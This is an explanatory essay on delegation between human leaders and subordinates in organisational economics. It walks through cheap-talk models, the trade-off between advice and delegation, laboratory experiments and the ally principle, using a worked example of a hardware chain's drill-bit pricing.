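# Delegation in organisations: getting subordinates to decide as an informed leader would

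## What a leader hands over and what can go wrong

Delegation means giving a subordinate the right to make a decision, wholly or within limits. The leader of a company, hospital ward or battalion rarely has time to look into every case herself, so she delegates some decisions to people who do. Economists call the leader the principal and the subordinate the agent. The agent usually knows things about the case that the principal does not, and he may not want quite what she wants. Most of the theory of delegation is based on those two facts.

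Suppose a chain of hardware shops lets a regional manager set prices. The sales director at head office can tell from monthly sales figures that the right price for a set of drill bits is between $10 and $11. Her best single estimate is $10.50. The regional manager knows that the only rival shop in town will close at the end of the month. If the director knew this too, she would charge $10.80. The manager would rather charge $10.90, because his bonus depends on the margin on each sale, while she also cares about keeping customers.

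The $10.80 is the leader's informed choice, the decision she would make if she had the subordinate's information. It combines her goals with his knowledge, and neither of them would choose it alone. His local information is what he knows about the town and she does not. His bias is the ten-cent difference between the price he wants and her informed choice. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe the risk of delegation in much the same terms, noting that an informed employee may take an action that the manager "would not have chosen had she possessed the same information".

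A subordinate may fail to decide as an informed leader would because he lacks the leader's goals, the information the case requires, or the right to act. He may lack her goals because nobody told him what they are, or because he knows them but wants something else. He can lack information even when he is the local expert. The regional manager has heard about the rival shop, but perhaps not that the supplier will raise its prices in spring. If he lacks the right to act, the price stays at $10.50 until someone approves his request, even if he shares her goals and has all the information. A leader needs to know which of these is missing, because the remedy for one can make another worse. If a manager wants higher margins than head office does, for example, giving him better market data helps him get them.

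### Two routes, and why neither is enough

A leader has two ways to get subordinates to make the choice she would make if she were informed. She can make their preferences match her own by hiring people who think as she does, training them, and promoting the ones whose decisions she likes. Or she can share knowledge and authority without trying to change their preferences. She tells people what she knows, hears what they know, and lets them decide or take part in deciding, although they may want something different.

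A deputy who shares all of a director's aims but knows nothing she doesn't can save her some time, but he won't improve her decisions. He will read the same monthly figures and set the same price she would have, $10.50. An expert who knows more but has other goals may set the wrong price on purpose. He knows that she would want $10.80 if she had his information, but he charges $10.90, or $12 if his bonus is steep enough. She may never learn from the monthly figures which of his prices the market justified.

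A subordinate who knows the market and also shares the leader's aims can be hard to find, because the job that gives a person local knowledge often narrows his concerns as well. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models a hierarchy with this pattern, using the example of a university that needs a professor of healthcare economics who will also lead a centre serving the whole university. The chair of the economics division knows exactly whom to hire but cares mainly about the division. The dean of the business school knows less but cares about the whole school. The president cares about the whole university and is no more likely than the dean to be informed. The model assumes, rather than shows, that the best-informed person is also the most partial. The assumption seems fair for many organisations, and where it holds, a leader who insists on like-minded subordinates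 will tend to get less knowledgeable ones.

### Where the knowledge sits and what it costs to move

The classic argument for letting the local person decide comes from a dispute over central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) distinguishes scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might plausibly hold, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek, an economist, gives the examples of a machine standing idle and a shipper who makes his living from the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers. He argues that statistics cannot convey this knowledge to the centre, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. The decision therefore has to be left to the "man on the spot". Hayek adds, though this is often left out when he is quoted, that the man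 on the spot cannot decide from his own surroundings alone and needs some news of the wider system. In a market he gets it from prices. A user of tin can tell from its price that it has become scarcer, and he doesn't need to know why. A regional manager often has no such signal from the rest of his company, so somebody has to tell him.

Hayek wrote about whole economies and assumed that people with the right to decide would use it well. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, applied his argument to firms and dropped that assumption. They call knowledge "specific" when it is hard to transfer and "general" when it is easy, and they count a transfer as complete only when the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it. A firm can then either move the knowledge to the person with the right to decide or move the right to the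 person with the knowledge. Moving the knowledge is harder than it looks. The regional manager could report the rival's closure in one line of an email, but he would first have to realise that the director needed this fact out of the hundreds he has picked up about the town. If he did not, he would have to send her all of them.

Moving a decision to a subordinate creates a cost from conflicting aims. Jensen and Meckling picture a decision right moving down the hierarchy from the chief executive's office. The cost of poor information falls as the right nears the people with the relevant knowledge, while the cost of conflicting aims rises by more with each level. The best place for the decision is the level at which one more step down would save exactly as much on information as it would lose to conflicting aims. Both costs remain at that level, so even an organisation that has placed every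 decision perfectly will make some poor ones of each kind. Jensen and Meckling offer these cost curves as an aid to thinking and do not estimate them, but they do describe two retailers in the 1980s where cheaper communication shifted the balance. Mrs. Fields' Cookies acquired systems that gave headquarters detailed and timely data from its shops, and headquarters began to direct them daily, sometimes hourly. J.C. Penney installed satellite television so that buyers in New York could show goods to store managers, who then chose stock to suit local taste. Mrs. Fields centralised because the shops' knowledge had become easier to send to headquarters, while Penney decentralised because the buyers' knowledge had become easier to send to the stores.

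### Who holds the decision

A leader can delegate only decisions she has the right to make. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) traces that right to how an employment contract differs from a sales contract. A seller agrees to supply a particular thing, whereas an employee agrees, in return for a wage, to let the employer choose later what he will do. Simon defines a boss as having authority over a worker when the worker permits her to select his behaviour. The worker normally permits this only within a limited set of actions, his "area of acceptance". The paper models when both sides would prefer this arrangement to a sale, and how wide the employer's authority should be. When a leader delegates, she gives back to employees some of the decisions that the employment contract gave her.

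Later writers disagree about what holds the worker to the bargain. In Raith's (2021) model, in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, dismissal is the employer's only sanction, and the worker obeys because the wage makes the job worth keeping. Baudry and Tinel (2004), in *Authority inside the firm*, think this is too simple. They cite the economist Scott Masten, who found in American case law that an employer can also recover damages from a disloyal employee, and they conclude that authority comes in degrees. On either account, authority is limited by what the leader knows, which matters a good deal for delegation. The sales director can order the regional manager to charge $10.50, but she can't order him to charge $10.80 because she doesn't know that is the price she wants.

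This is why someone can hold the right to decide without actually deciding. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, introduced the terms economists now use for this distinction. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over it. Shareholders have formal authority over a board they barely influence, and top executives often approve the projects their divisions propose with little scrutiny.

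Aghion and Tirole explain why leaders approve proposals they have not checked, without assuming that anyone is lazy or weak. A subordinate studies several possible projects and recommends the one he likes best. If the leader has studied them too, she picks her own favourite and may overrule him. If she has not, she knows that at least one project would do her serious harm, but not which one. She approves his recommendation because, as long as their aims overlap a little, it is worth something to her on average. An overloaded leader therefore delegates in practice, whether or not she means to. If E is the chance that she is informed and e is the chance that he is, he makes the effective choice with probability (1 − E) × e. For example, if a director studies one proposal in five and her subordinate studies nine in ten, she keeps all of the formal authority but he decides 72 per cent of the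 cases.

A leader can also make the opposite mistake and keep a decision that a subordinate has the knowledge and the right goals to make. The managers in Dessein and Holden's model enjoy making decisions for its own sake, so they may keep ones they know too little to make. Dessein and Holden cite laboratory work by Bartling, Fehr and Herz, who found that people valued the right to decide at about 17 per cent of the money at stake, on top of anything the right helped them to earn.

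Delegation can go wrong when a subordinate is a yes-man, who reports or recommends what he thinks the leader already believes or wants to hear, so his local information never reaches her. It can also go wrong through malicious compliance, where a subordinate follows an order or rule to the letter while knowing that this defeats its purpose. For example, a manager told to match every rival's price might match the prices in a rival's closing-down sale.

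### A worked example

A small model, standard in this field, defines these quantities exactly. Let θ (theta) be the right action in a given case, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the subordinate sees θ. The leader wants the action a to equal θ, and her loss is the squared distance between them, (a − θ)², so doubling the distance quadruples her loss. The subordinate wants θ + b, where b is his bias. In the hardware chain, 0 stands for $10 and 1 for $11. The rival shop's closing puts θ at 0.8, and the manager's preference for margin makes b equal to 0.1.

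When she knows θ, she chooses a = θ and her loss is zero. If she has to decide without knowing θ, she must choose one action for all its possible values, and her average loss is the average of (a − θ)² as θ runs from 0 to 1. This equals a² − a + 1/3, or (a − 1/2)² + 1/12. She minimises it by choosing the midpoint, a = 1/2, which leaves an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. In the shops, that corresponds to a typical error of about 29 cents. The like-minded deputy in the next office has b = 0 but doesn't see θ either, so he also chooses 1/2, and her average loss is again 1/12.

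The set-up goes back to a 1982 model of strategic communication by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. It makes an important simplification by assuming that the bias b is the same in every case and that the leader knows it, whereas real conflicts of interest may come and go. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's laboratory game, the manager and the worker want the same project in three situations out of four. In the other, the manager's best project gives her 120 points and the worker 10, while the worker's best project gives him 120 and her 10. Only the worker knows which situation they are in.

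### When the informed choice is wrong

A loss of zero in the worked example means that the action matches what the leader would have chosen had she seen θ, not that the action is good. Jensen and Meckling set the cost of conflicting aims at zero when the chief executive decides everything, but they concede in a footnote that this assumes she has no such conflict with herself. That assumption is clearly too generous for leaders in the middle of a hierarchy. In Dessein and Holden's university, the chair's leader is the dean. With perfect information, she would still hire the professor who did most for the business school, even if another candidate would have served the university better.

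A leader's judgement can be wrong, as well as her aims. Suppose the rival shop is closing because its customers have started to buy their tools online. The sales director, on hearing of the closure, may want to raise the price because she thinks customers now have nowhere else to go, when a higher price would send the rest online too. A regional manager who understands this will want to charge less than her informed choice. The definition counts him as biased, by the difference between his price and hers, and does not distinguish him from a colleague who is after a bonus.

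## Deciding whether to keep the decision, ask for advice or hand it over

The sales director of the hardware chain can set the price of drill bits from her monthly figures, ask the regional manager what he knows before setting it, or let him set it. In the worked example, her average loss from using the monthly figures alone is 0.083. In the standard theory, asking him lets her keep the last word but gives her less information than she hopes for, and she does better to let him decide unless his bias is large. Later models and laboratory experiments only partly support that conclusion.

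### Why advice turns vague

The regional manager knows that the informed choice is $10.80, but he would prefer $10.90. If the director charged whatever price he named, he would name $10.90. She knows about his bonus, so she takes ten cents off. He expects this, so he names $11.00. However much she takes off, he gains by overstating the informed choice by ten cents more than that, so she can't rely on any exact figure he gives her.

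Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what the manager can still tell the director. They assume "cheap talk", meaning that the subordinate can send any message without penalty and the leader cannot check it. The subordinate then reports, in effect, only which broad category the case falls into. With b = 0.1, the manager can credibly say "low" or "high", with the border at θ = 0.3, or $10.30. The director's best price is the middle of the category she hears, which is $10.15 for "low" and $10.65 for "high". A manager who sees a θ of exactly 0.3 wants $10.40, which is 25 cents from either price, so he doesn't mind which he gets. Below the border he prefers the lower price and above it the higher one, so he has no reason to lie. On learning that the rival shop will close, he says "high", and she charges $10.65, 15 cents less than her informed choice.

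The manager cannot make finer distinctions, because each category has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Otherwise a manager near the border between two categories would gain by claiming the higher one. Two categories, 0.3 and 0.7 wide, fit between 0 and 1. With three, the second would have to be at least 0.4 wide and the third at least 0.8, which adds up to more than 1. A smaller bias leaves room for more categories, with three possible at 0.05. Once the bias reaches 0.25, there is only one category, and the director learns nothing by asking.

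With N categories, the leader's average loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is what she would lose if the categories were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. When b = 0.1, the lowest average loss she can get from advice is about 0.031, with N = 2. She and the subordinate could also get stuck in a habit where he says anything and she ignores it, because neither would gain by changing alone.

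The manager doesn't gain from his bias either. The director corrects for it, so her prices are right on average and he gets no extra margin. Her imprecision also hurts him. His average loss, measured from the price he wants, is 0.041 when he only advises and zero when he sets the price himself.

### What it costs to hand over

If the director lets him set the price, it moves with the local market but is always ten cents too high. Her loss is b², or 0.01, about a third of her loss when she asks for advice.

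| Bias b | Leader decides alone | Leader asks for advice | Leader hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) makes this comparison and shows that, in this model, handing over the decision is better than asking for advice whenever advice conveys any information. Deciding alone is best only when the bias b exceeds 1/(2√3), or about 0.29. When b is between 0.25 and 0.29, the manager can't credibly tell the director anything about prices, but she should still let him set them. The advantage of handing over is proportionally greatest when the two nearly agree. For small biases, the loss is about b/3 with advice and b² with handing over, so halving the bias halves the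 loss from advice and quarters the loss from handing over.

She might hope to do better by asking him for the exact figure and promising to use it. If he believes her, he names the price he wants, and the result is the same as delegation, but she will then be tempted to take ten cents off. If he names the price she wants, he is trusting her not to adjust it. Ottaviani describes delegation as a simple way for the leader to commit herself. She accepts prices she knows are slightly wrong because she would lose the information they contain if she tried to correct them. Limiting the manager's choice can reduce her loss a little further, and a ceiling of $10.90 would bring it down to about 0.0087.

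*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that the result holds well beyond this example. A leader prefers handing over the decision to asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty, so the size of the bias means little by itself. Suppose the director had known from her figures that the right price was between $10.70 and $10.90. If she charged $10.80 without asking anyone, her typical error would be about six cents. Handing the decision to the same manager, whose bias is still ten cents, would then be worse than deciding alone.

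Many leaders hand over a decision but keep a veto. Dessein finds that keeping the veto typically leaves the leader worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A manager who fears a veto proposes a price he expects the leader to accept, so his proposals follow his information less closely. However, *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites work by Anthony Marino in which a veto can help even when the bias is small, because it deters the subordinate from proposing poor projects. Dessein also identifies cases in which the leader does best to give the decision to an intermediary instead of the informed subordinate.

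### When advice does as well or better

The case for handing over depends on the leader knowing which way the subordinate is biased. Suppose the director doesn't know whether the manager's bonus rewards margin or volume, so his bias is equally likely to be ten cents up or ten cents down. When he asks for $10.70, her informed choice is either $10.60 or $10.80, and the best she can do is choose $10.70. Because she doesn't adjust his figure, he has no reason to distort it. She overrules him only near the ends of the range, where she won't go above $10.90 or below $10.10. Ottaviani shows that her loss from asking for advice is then about 0.0087, against 0.01 from handing over, so advice becomes slightly better. If she found out which way he was biased, she would start to discount what he said, and her loss from advice would rise to 0.031.

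A manager's bias may also depend on the facts of the case. He may, for example, want what the director wants except when a large order would earn him a bonus. Dessein's result does not hold in all such cases, and either asking the manager for advice or handing him the decision may work better.

It also doesn't carry over to decisions with only two options. Garfagnini and colleagues study choices such as whether to grant a mortgage, where a loan officer who earns money on completed loans advises an underwriter. The officer recommends some loans that the underwriter would refuse if she knew what he knows. If his bias is small, she follows his advice anyway, because the loans he recommends are good enough on average, and the bank makes the same loans as it would if he decided. Because he can only say yes or no, he can't exaggerate by degrees. If his bias is large, she does better to keep the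 decision and ignore him. If she has information of her own, such as the applicant's record with the bank, asking for advice is better than handing over the decision, even if she hands over only the cases she finds doubtful.

These models assume that the subordinate already has his information. If he still has to gather it, what he looks for depends on whether he will decide or advise. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert chooses how much to learn about what suits him and how much about what suits the leader. If he will make the decision, he learns what is best for himself. If he will only advise, he knows that the leader will discount advice based on his own interests, and in some settings he gathers information that is equally useful to both. Advice then works better than delegation. For example, a regional manager who sets his own prices might study only margins, while one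 who has to persuade the director might also find out which customers come back. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a different model, in which learning takes effort from the subordinate, and finds that advice and delegation perform equally well. Asking for advice can also lead a subordinate to learn less, because he may not bother to learn much if he expects the leader to overrule him.

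The other weak point is the assumption that lying has no downside for the liar. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) explains, an older line of theory assumes that people can withhold information but not lie about it, because the listener can verify what they say. The manager could prove the rival shop's closure, for example, by sending a photograph of the notice in its window. Between these extremes are people who can lie but dislike doing it. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that in Kartik's model this dislike can make advice more informative and more attractive relative to delegation.

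Gullible leaders can have a similar effect. Suppose the manager advises several directors, half of whom charge whatever he says, and he can't tell which. In Ottaviani's model, he adds 20 cents to every figure. He doesn't add more because the gullible directors would then charge much more than even he wants. The wary directors subtract the 20 cents and learn θ exactly, so their loss falls to zero, while the gullible ones overcharge by 20 cents.

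### What people do in the laboratory

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran their experiment with 466 people at the University of Amsterdam. Half played leaders (called "managers" in the experiment) and half played subordinates ("workers"). Each pair had to choose one of three projects, A, B or C. In the three situations where their interests agreed, the best project paid each of them 80 or 100 points. When their interests conflicted, the leader wanted A, the subordinate wanted C, and B was a compromise that paid each of them 80 points. Only the subordinate could see whether there was a conflict, but both players knew the chance that their interests agreed, which the researchers set at 75, 60 or 40 per cent.

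A leader could keep the decision and receive one message, or delegate and rule out some projects. If both players care only about points, a leader who delegates should allow all three projects when interests agree more than 70 per cent of the time. Between about 52 and 70 per cent, she should rule out C. Below that, she should allow only A, which is the same as deciding alone. The table shows the leader's expected points under each rule and the share of leaders who kept the decision when they had the choice.

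| Chance that interests agree | Only A allowed | A or B allowed | All allowed | Leaders who kept the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 63% |
| 60% | 64 | 70 | 60 | 65% |
| 40% | 82.7 | 73.3 | 43.3 | 71% |

Theory gives no clear prediction about whether leaders should keep the decision. At 75 and 60 per cent, advice can beat every form of delegation, but only if both players settle on a rather subtle pattern. When there is a conflict, the subordinate must sometimes recommend C and sometimes B, and a leader who is advised to choose C must sometimes choose A. If they don't find this pattern, delegation does slightly better than advice at 75 per cent and equally well at 60.

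The subordinates were mostly truthful when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, they admitted the conflict or declined to advise in only 2, 7 and 12 per cent of cases, in the order of the table. The rest of the time they nearly always argued for B or C. Leaders seem to have sensed this, since they followed a message favouring C only half the time at 75 per cent agreement and about a third of the time at 60 per cent.

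Most leaders kept the decision at every level of agreement, and the differences between the levels were not statistically significant. Leaders were even more reluctant to delegate when the researchers removed the option of ruling out projects. In that case, 85 per cent kept the decision at 60 per cent agreement, and 94 per cent did so at 40 per cent agreement. They may have kept it partly because they liked being in control, but their answers to questions about power and control did not predict their choices. Leaders who had earned more from delegation than from advice in the practice rounds were more likely to delegate.

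Keeping the decision was a reasonable choice on the whole. When the researchers required leaders either to take advice or to hand the decision over, leaders earned significantly more with advice at 60 per cent agreement, with no significant difference at 75 or 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, leaders would have earned more under either arrangement by choosing A every time without consulting anyone. Many of them had a good message but would still have done better without it, because they sometimes chose B when the odds favoured A.

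The subordinates in this experiment often told the truth, but they did so when it suited them. In a separate game where lying always paid, 34 per cent of them never lied, but this hardly predicted who lied to the leader about a conflict. The form of the message made some difference. At 60 per cent agreement, subordinates who could only state facts were open about the conflict in 15.7 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent for those who could only recommend a project. A leader may therefore learn slightly more by asking "What is happening in the town?" than by asking "What should we charge?", although most subordinates lied about a conflict either way.

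Lai and Lim's earlier paper, *Authority and communication in the laboratory* (2012), compared two games without the option of partial delegation. In one, the leader was better off keeping the decision even if she learned nothing, and leaders almost always kept it. In the other, theory predicted that advice would be uninformative and that the leader should delegate. Most leaders did, but a fair number kept the decision. Lai and Lim attribute this to leaders' belief that subordinates would be less than fully strategic and would tell them something useful, which the subordinates did. Leaders in both experiments had some reason to expect more from advice than the theory predicts. However, the participants were strangers exchanging set messages about a conflict whose odds they knew, whereas a leader at work often has to guess those odds.

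### Decisions that have to fit together

*Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) finds that when two linked decisions depend on the same local information, a leader may gain by handing over one to get better advice on the other. Suppose the director sets the stock of power tools in a town, and either she or the local manager sets the advertising budget. More stock makes advertising more worthwhile, and more advertising makes stock more worthwhile. If she controls both, a manager who wants a bigger operation overstates demand. If he controls the advertising, she adjusts the stock to the spending she expects from him, and in Alonso's model this reduces what he gains by overstating demand. Sharing control helps the leader only when the conflict is mild and the subordinate wants more than she does. It leaves her worse off when the two activities are substitutes, such as leaflets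 and radio advertising, and she should then keep both decisions or hand over both.

The problem changes when the decisions belong to different units. Suppose the chain has a northern and a southern region. Taken separately, the best price is $10.80 in the north and $10.20 in the south. Customers compare prices online, so the chain also loses money when the two prices differ. Suppose the total loss is the squared difference between each region's price and its best price, plus the squared gap between the two regions' prices. If each region charges its own best price, the gap creates a loss of 0.36. A single price of $10.50 reduces the loss to 0.18. A director who knew the conditions in both regions would charge $10.60 in the north and $10.40 in the south, for a loss of 0.12.

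If the two managers share what they know and set their own prices, each caring about his own region and half the loss from the gap between the two prices, they choose $10.65 and $10.35. The total loss is 0.135, only slightly worse than under the informed director, because the managers care about the gap too. If the gap mattered ten times as much, they would move to $10.53 and $10.47 without being told to. The loss would then be 0.179, against 0.171 under the informed director, so the disadvantage of letting them decide would fall by about half.

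The example assumes that everyone tells the truth. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, drop that assumption and find that a greater need for coordination improves communication between divisions but worsens communication with headquarters. When prices need to match, each manager wants the other to know what price he plans to set. But if headquarters sets the prices, he knows it will pull both towards the middle, so he exaggerates his local conditions to shift the compromise his way. Decentralisation can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important, contrary to the usual advice to centralise whatever has to match. Heikki Rantakari studied the same trade-off in 2008.

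However, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek also find that division managers tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other. Headquarters can therefore know more about local conditions than the managers do, although it observes none of them directly. In *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (2015), the same three economists show that a centralised firm can adapt better to local information even when conflicts of interest are negligible. In the example of the two regions, this might happen because the right price in the north depends partly on conditions in the south. The northern manager, like Hayek's man on the spot, may know nothing about those conditions.

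An experiment by Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, provides a stronger case for keeping the decision at headquarters. Each group had a leader and two subordinates, who both gained by acting alike but disagreed about which action to take. Only the subordinates knew which joint action would produce the most in total. A safe joint action needed no information and paid them equally. When the subordinates decided and could exchange only set messages or none, they often failed to coordinate and earned less than the safe action would have paid. When they decided and could chat freely, they coordinated but often settled for the safe action. Groups did significantly better than the safe action only when the leader decided and all three could chat freely, and they then achieved about half of the possible gain.

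Theory predicts that the leader in this game will learn nothing, because each subordinate wants to steer her towards his own favourite. But the subordinates almost never lied in free chat. The researchers tried to reproduce this with a richer set of fixed messages, but lying fell by less than half as much and the groups did no better. They don't know why free conversation has this effect. Their result suggests that models of cheap talk underestimate how well a leader can do by keeping the decision and talking freely with her subordinates first. Brandts and Cooper give wireless standards in the 1990s as an example of coordination outside the laboratory. The United States largely left the standards to firms, while Europe used a more centralised process. The American firms had good technical information but failed for a long time to agree on one technology.

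### What to check before choosing

A leader can begin by comparing the subordinate's bias with her own typical error. The loss from handing over is the square of his bias, and the loss from deciding alone is the square of her error, so she should prefer whichever option has the smaller figure. In the director's case, his bias is ten cents and her typical error is 29, so handing over is better than deciding alone. She can estimate both figures from past cases in which the facts eventually came out, by comparing what she would have charged without his information, what she would have charged with it, and what he wanted. If his bias varies from case to case, she should average its square, because a few large conflicts can do more harm than many small ones.

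She also needs to know how often he is really informed. Ottaviani considers an adviser who knows θ with probability t and otherwise has a worthless impression that he can't tell from knowledge. Her expected loss from handing over is then (1 − t²)/12 + b². With a ten-cent bias, the manager has to be informed only about 35 per cent of the time for this to beat deciding alone. If he is informed half the time, she can tolerate a bias of up to 14 cents. The less often he is informed, the less bias she can tolerate.

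Before handing over a decision, the leader should ask whether the subordinate could show her the facts. If a photograph or a supplier's letter settles the matter, she can make the informed choice herself. If the facts are hard to verify, a conversation before she decides is worthwhile, particularly when the choice is between yes and no, she has information of her own, or she doesn't know which way he leans. If another region's results depend on the price, she should find out whether the managers bear enough of the loss from a mismatch to talk to each other honestly.

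Finally, she should consider whether she will leave the decision alone once she has handed it over. When the first price of $10.90 arrives, she will know it is probably ten cents too high and be tempted to correct it. If she does, the manager will start choosing his figures with her correction in mind. She will then be asking for advice again, and her average loss will rise from 0.01 to at least 0.031.

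## Choosing a subordinate who wants the same or one who knows more

When the regional manager of the hardware chain leaves, the sales director has to choose a successor from candidates who differ in what they want and how much they know about the town. Political scientists start from the ally principle, which Jo (2010) defines in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* as the rule that a leader picks the subordinate whose goals are closest to her own. The rule holds when other things are equal, so between two managers who know the town equally well, the director should choose the one with the smaller bias.

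In *Delegating to Enemies* (2012), the legal scholars Gersen and Vermeule state the principle as a claim about how much authority a leader gives to someone who shares her preferences, which is a separate question from whom she appoints. Jo describes a model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty in which a legislature gives more freedom to an agency whose goals are far from its own, but would still rather deal with an ally. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) even contains a case in which the leader gives the subordinate no freedom once their preferences are close enough.

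The evidence on the principle is also mostly about how much freedom to give a subordinate. Researchers have no good measure of what an agency wants, so they ask whether American legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. According to Jo's review, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government after the Second World War. Craig Volden found no such link in state welfare programmes between 1935 and 1996. Neither result helps the director much in deciding whom to hire.

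### Trading bias against ignorance

The worked example has so far assumed that the subordinate knows θ, the right action, exactly. Suppose instead that he has only an estimate of θ, with an average squared error of v. His action is this estimate plus his bias b. If his errors average zero, the leader's average loss is v + b².

| Who decides | v | b | Average loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
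| The director, from her monthly figures | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 | 29 cents |
| A perfect copy who knows the town a little | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 20 cents |
| An expert with a small bias | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 14 cents |
| The same expert with a larger bias | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 22 cents |

The director's loss from delegating to an expert with a ten-cent bias is half the loss from delegating to a subordinate who wants the same as the director. The expert remains the better choice until his bias, b, reaches about 17 cents. At that point b² equals 0.03, the amount by which his better knowledge reduces the loss.

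Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, examined a broad family of such models. As Jo reports, they found that the ally principle holds when every candidate is fully informed, but can fail when candidates are not fully informed or differ in ability. They also found that surprisingly few results in the field depend on the leader's dislike of risk. This is some reassurance about the squared losses used here, which assume that the leader dislikes risk.

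Jo's own exception concerns hierarchy. A regional manager rarely sets every price himself. His shop managers propose prices, and he overrules them only when it is worth the trouble. Suppose the shop managers want prices 30 cents above the director's informed choice, and the regional manager accepts anything within ten cents of the price he wants. If he shares the director's preferences exactly, the shop managers will propose a price ten cents too high and he will accept it. If he prefers prices ten cents below her informed choice, they will propose exactly the price she wants. In Jo's model, when a unit's staff disagree with the leader and she can freely choose its head, she never picks someone who shares her preferences exactly.

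### When a biased subordinate knows too much

According to the formula, more knowledge always helps if the bias stays the same. This is true when the subordinate acts freely on what he knows, but more knowledge may not help when the leader restricts his choices or only asks for his advice.

In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) ask whether a leader who sets a list of permitted actions would rather have an expert or an equally biased amateur choose from it. Suppose the right price is equally likely to be $10.00, $10.33, $10.67 or $11.00, and both candidates want a price 35 cents higher. The expert knows which of the four prices is right, while the amateur knows only whether it is in the lower or the upper pair. The leader's best list for the expert is about $10.18, $10.53 and $10.84, which gives her an average loss of 0.031. Her best list for the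 amateur is $10.18 and $10.85, and her average loss is lower, at 0.028.

The expert does slightly worse because he knows exactly when he would benefit from moving up the list. To stop him, the director has to space the listed prices in a way that fits the true prices badly. The amateur knows less precisely what the true price is, so he has fewer chances to do this. The amateur's advantage is small in this example, and Anesi and Seidmann show that it disappears when the bias is low, or so high that delegating to the expert has no value.

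Advisers create a similar problem. In *Competence and Advice*, Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024) model an official who can hide evidence but not forge it, and who wants policy to stay closer to the status quo than the leader does. In one example, an ambassador suspects that the president's staff want evidence of corruption abroad to use against a political rival. He keeps quiet and risks reassignment, because his replacement would probably know less and so do less harm.

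In the model, the leader rewards the official for reporting. Suppose his evidence would lead her to change policy by m, while he wants only a fraction 1 − c of that change. If he reports it, policy goes cm further than he wants. If he hides it and she leaves policy alone, policy falls short by (1 − c)m. When c is above one half, he hides the evidence whenever (2c − 1)m² exceeds the reward, so he reports minor findings and suppresses major ones. The leader changes policy more in response to a more competent official's evidence, so he suppresses more of it.

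Suppose the leader's loss without advice is 1, and officials report only findings that would move policy by at most one standard deviation of the right policy. An official who knows the right policy exactly reports 68 per cent of the time and reduces her loss to 0.80. One whose evidence accounts for half of the variation in the right policy reports 84 per cent of the time and reduces it to 0.79. If the evidence accounts for a quarter, the loss is 0.82. A moderately competent adviser is therefore best for this leader, but only by a small margin.

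The leader could order officials to disclose the information they have. Denisenko and colleagues find that this works if the information already exists, and that it works best with competent officials. If officials have to gather the information first, the competent ones respond to the order by not gathering it.

### Choosing someone because he disagrees

In the table, each candidate's knowledge is fixed. In practice, a candidate has to work to learn more, and how hard he works may depend on whether he agrees with the leader. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who has the same goals as the leader but expects the facts to turn out differently.

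Suppose the director expects the right price to be $10.50, and a candidate who shares her goals expects it to be $10.70. If he finds evidence, each of them will move halfway from their own expectation to the price it points to. If he finds none, she will charge $10.50, which he thinks is 20 cents too low. He expects evidence to point to about $10.70, which would lead her to charge $10.60, only ten cents too low in his view. If losses are measured as the squared distance from the right price, persuading her is worth 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 to him. Anyone with her goals would also gain 0.042 from a better-informed price, so his incentive to search is about 70 per cent stronger than that of a candidate who shares both her goals and her expectation.

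He also searches for evidence to avoid suspicion. The director knows that he might hide evidence that supports a low price, so when he reports finding nothing, she lowers her estimate a little. He can prevent this only by finding something he can show her. He does hide some evidence, and he hides more the further his opinion is from hers. Che and Kartik show that the leader still gains from a small difference of opinion, because a subordinate who disagrees slightly hides almost nothing, and the benefit of his extra effort outweighs that small loss.

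A candidate who differs in his goals is less useful in this way. If he just likes high prices, he has no reason to expect the evidence to persuade the director. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, small differences in goals leave the leader worse off than a like-minded adviser would, and only very large ones leave her better off. By contrast, in Ilinov and colleagues' model, where learning takes effort, a leader can get the same results by hiring for unusual beliefs as by hiring for unusual preferences, as long as the subordinate basically wants his action to fit the facts. Without that condition, choosing the right preferences can work better than choosing the right beliefs.

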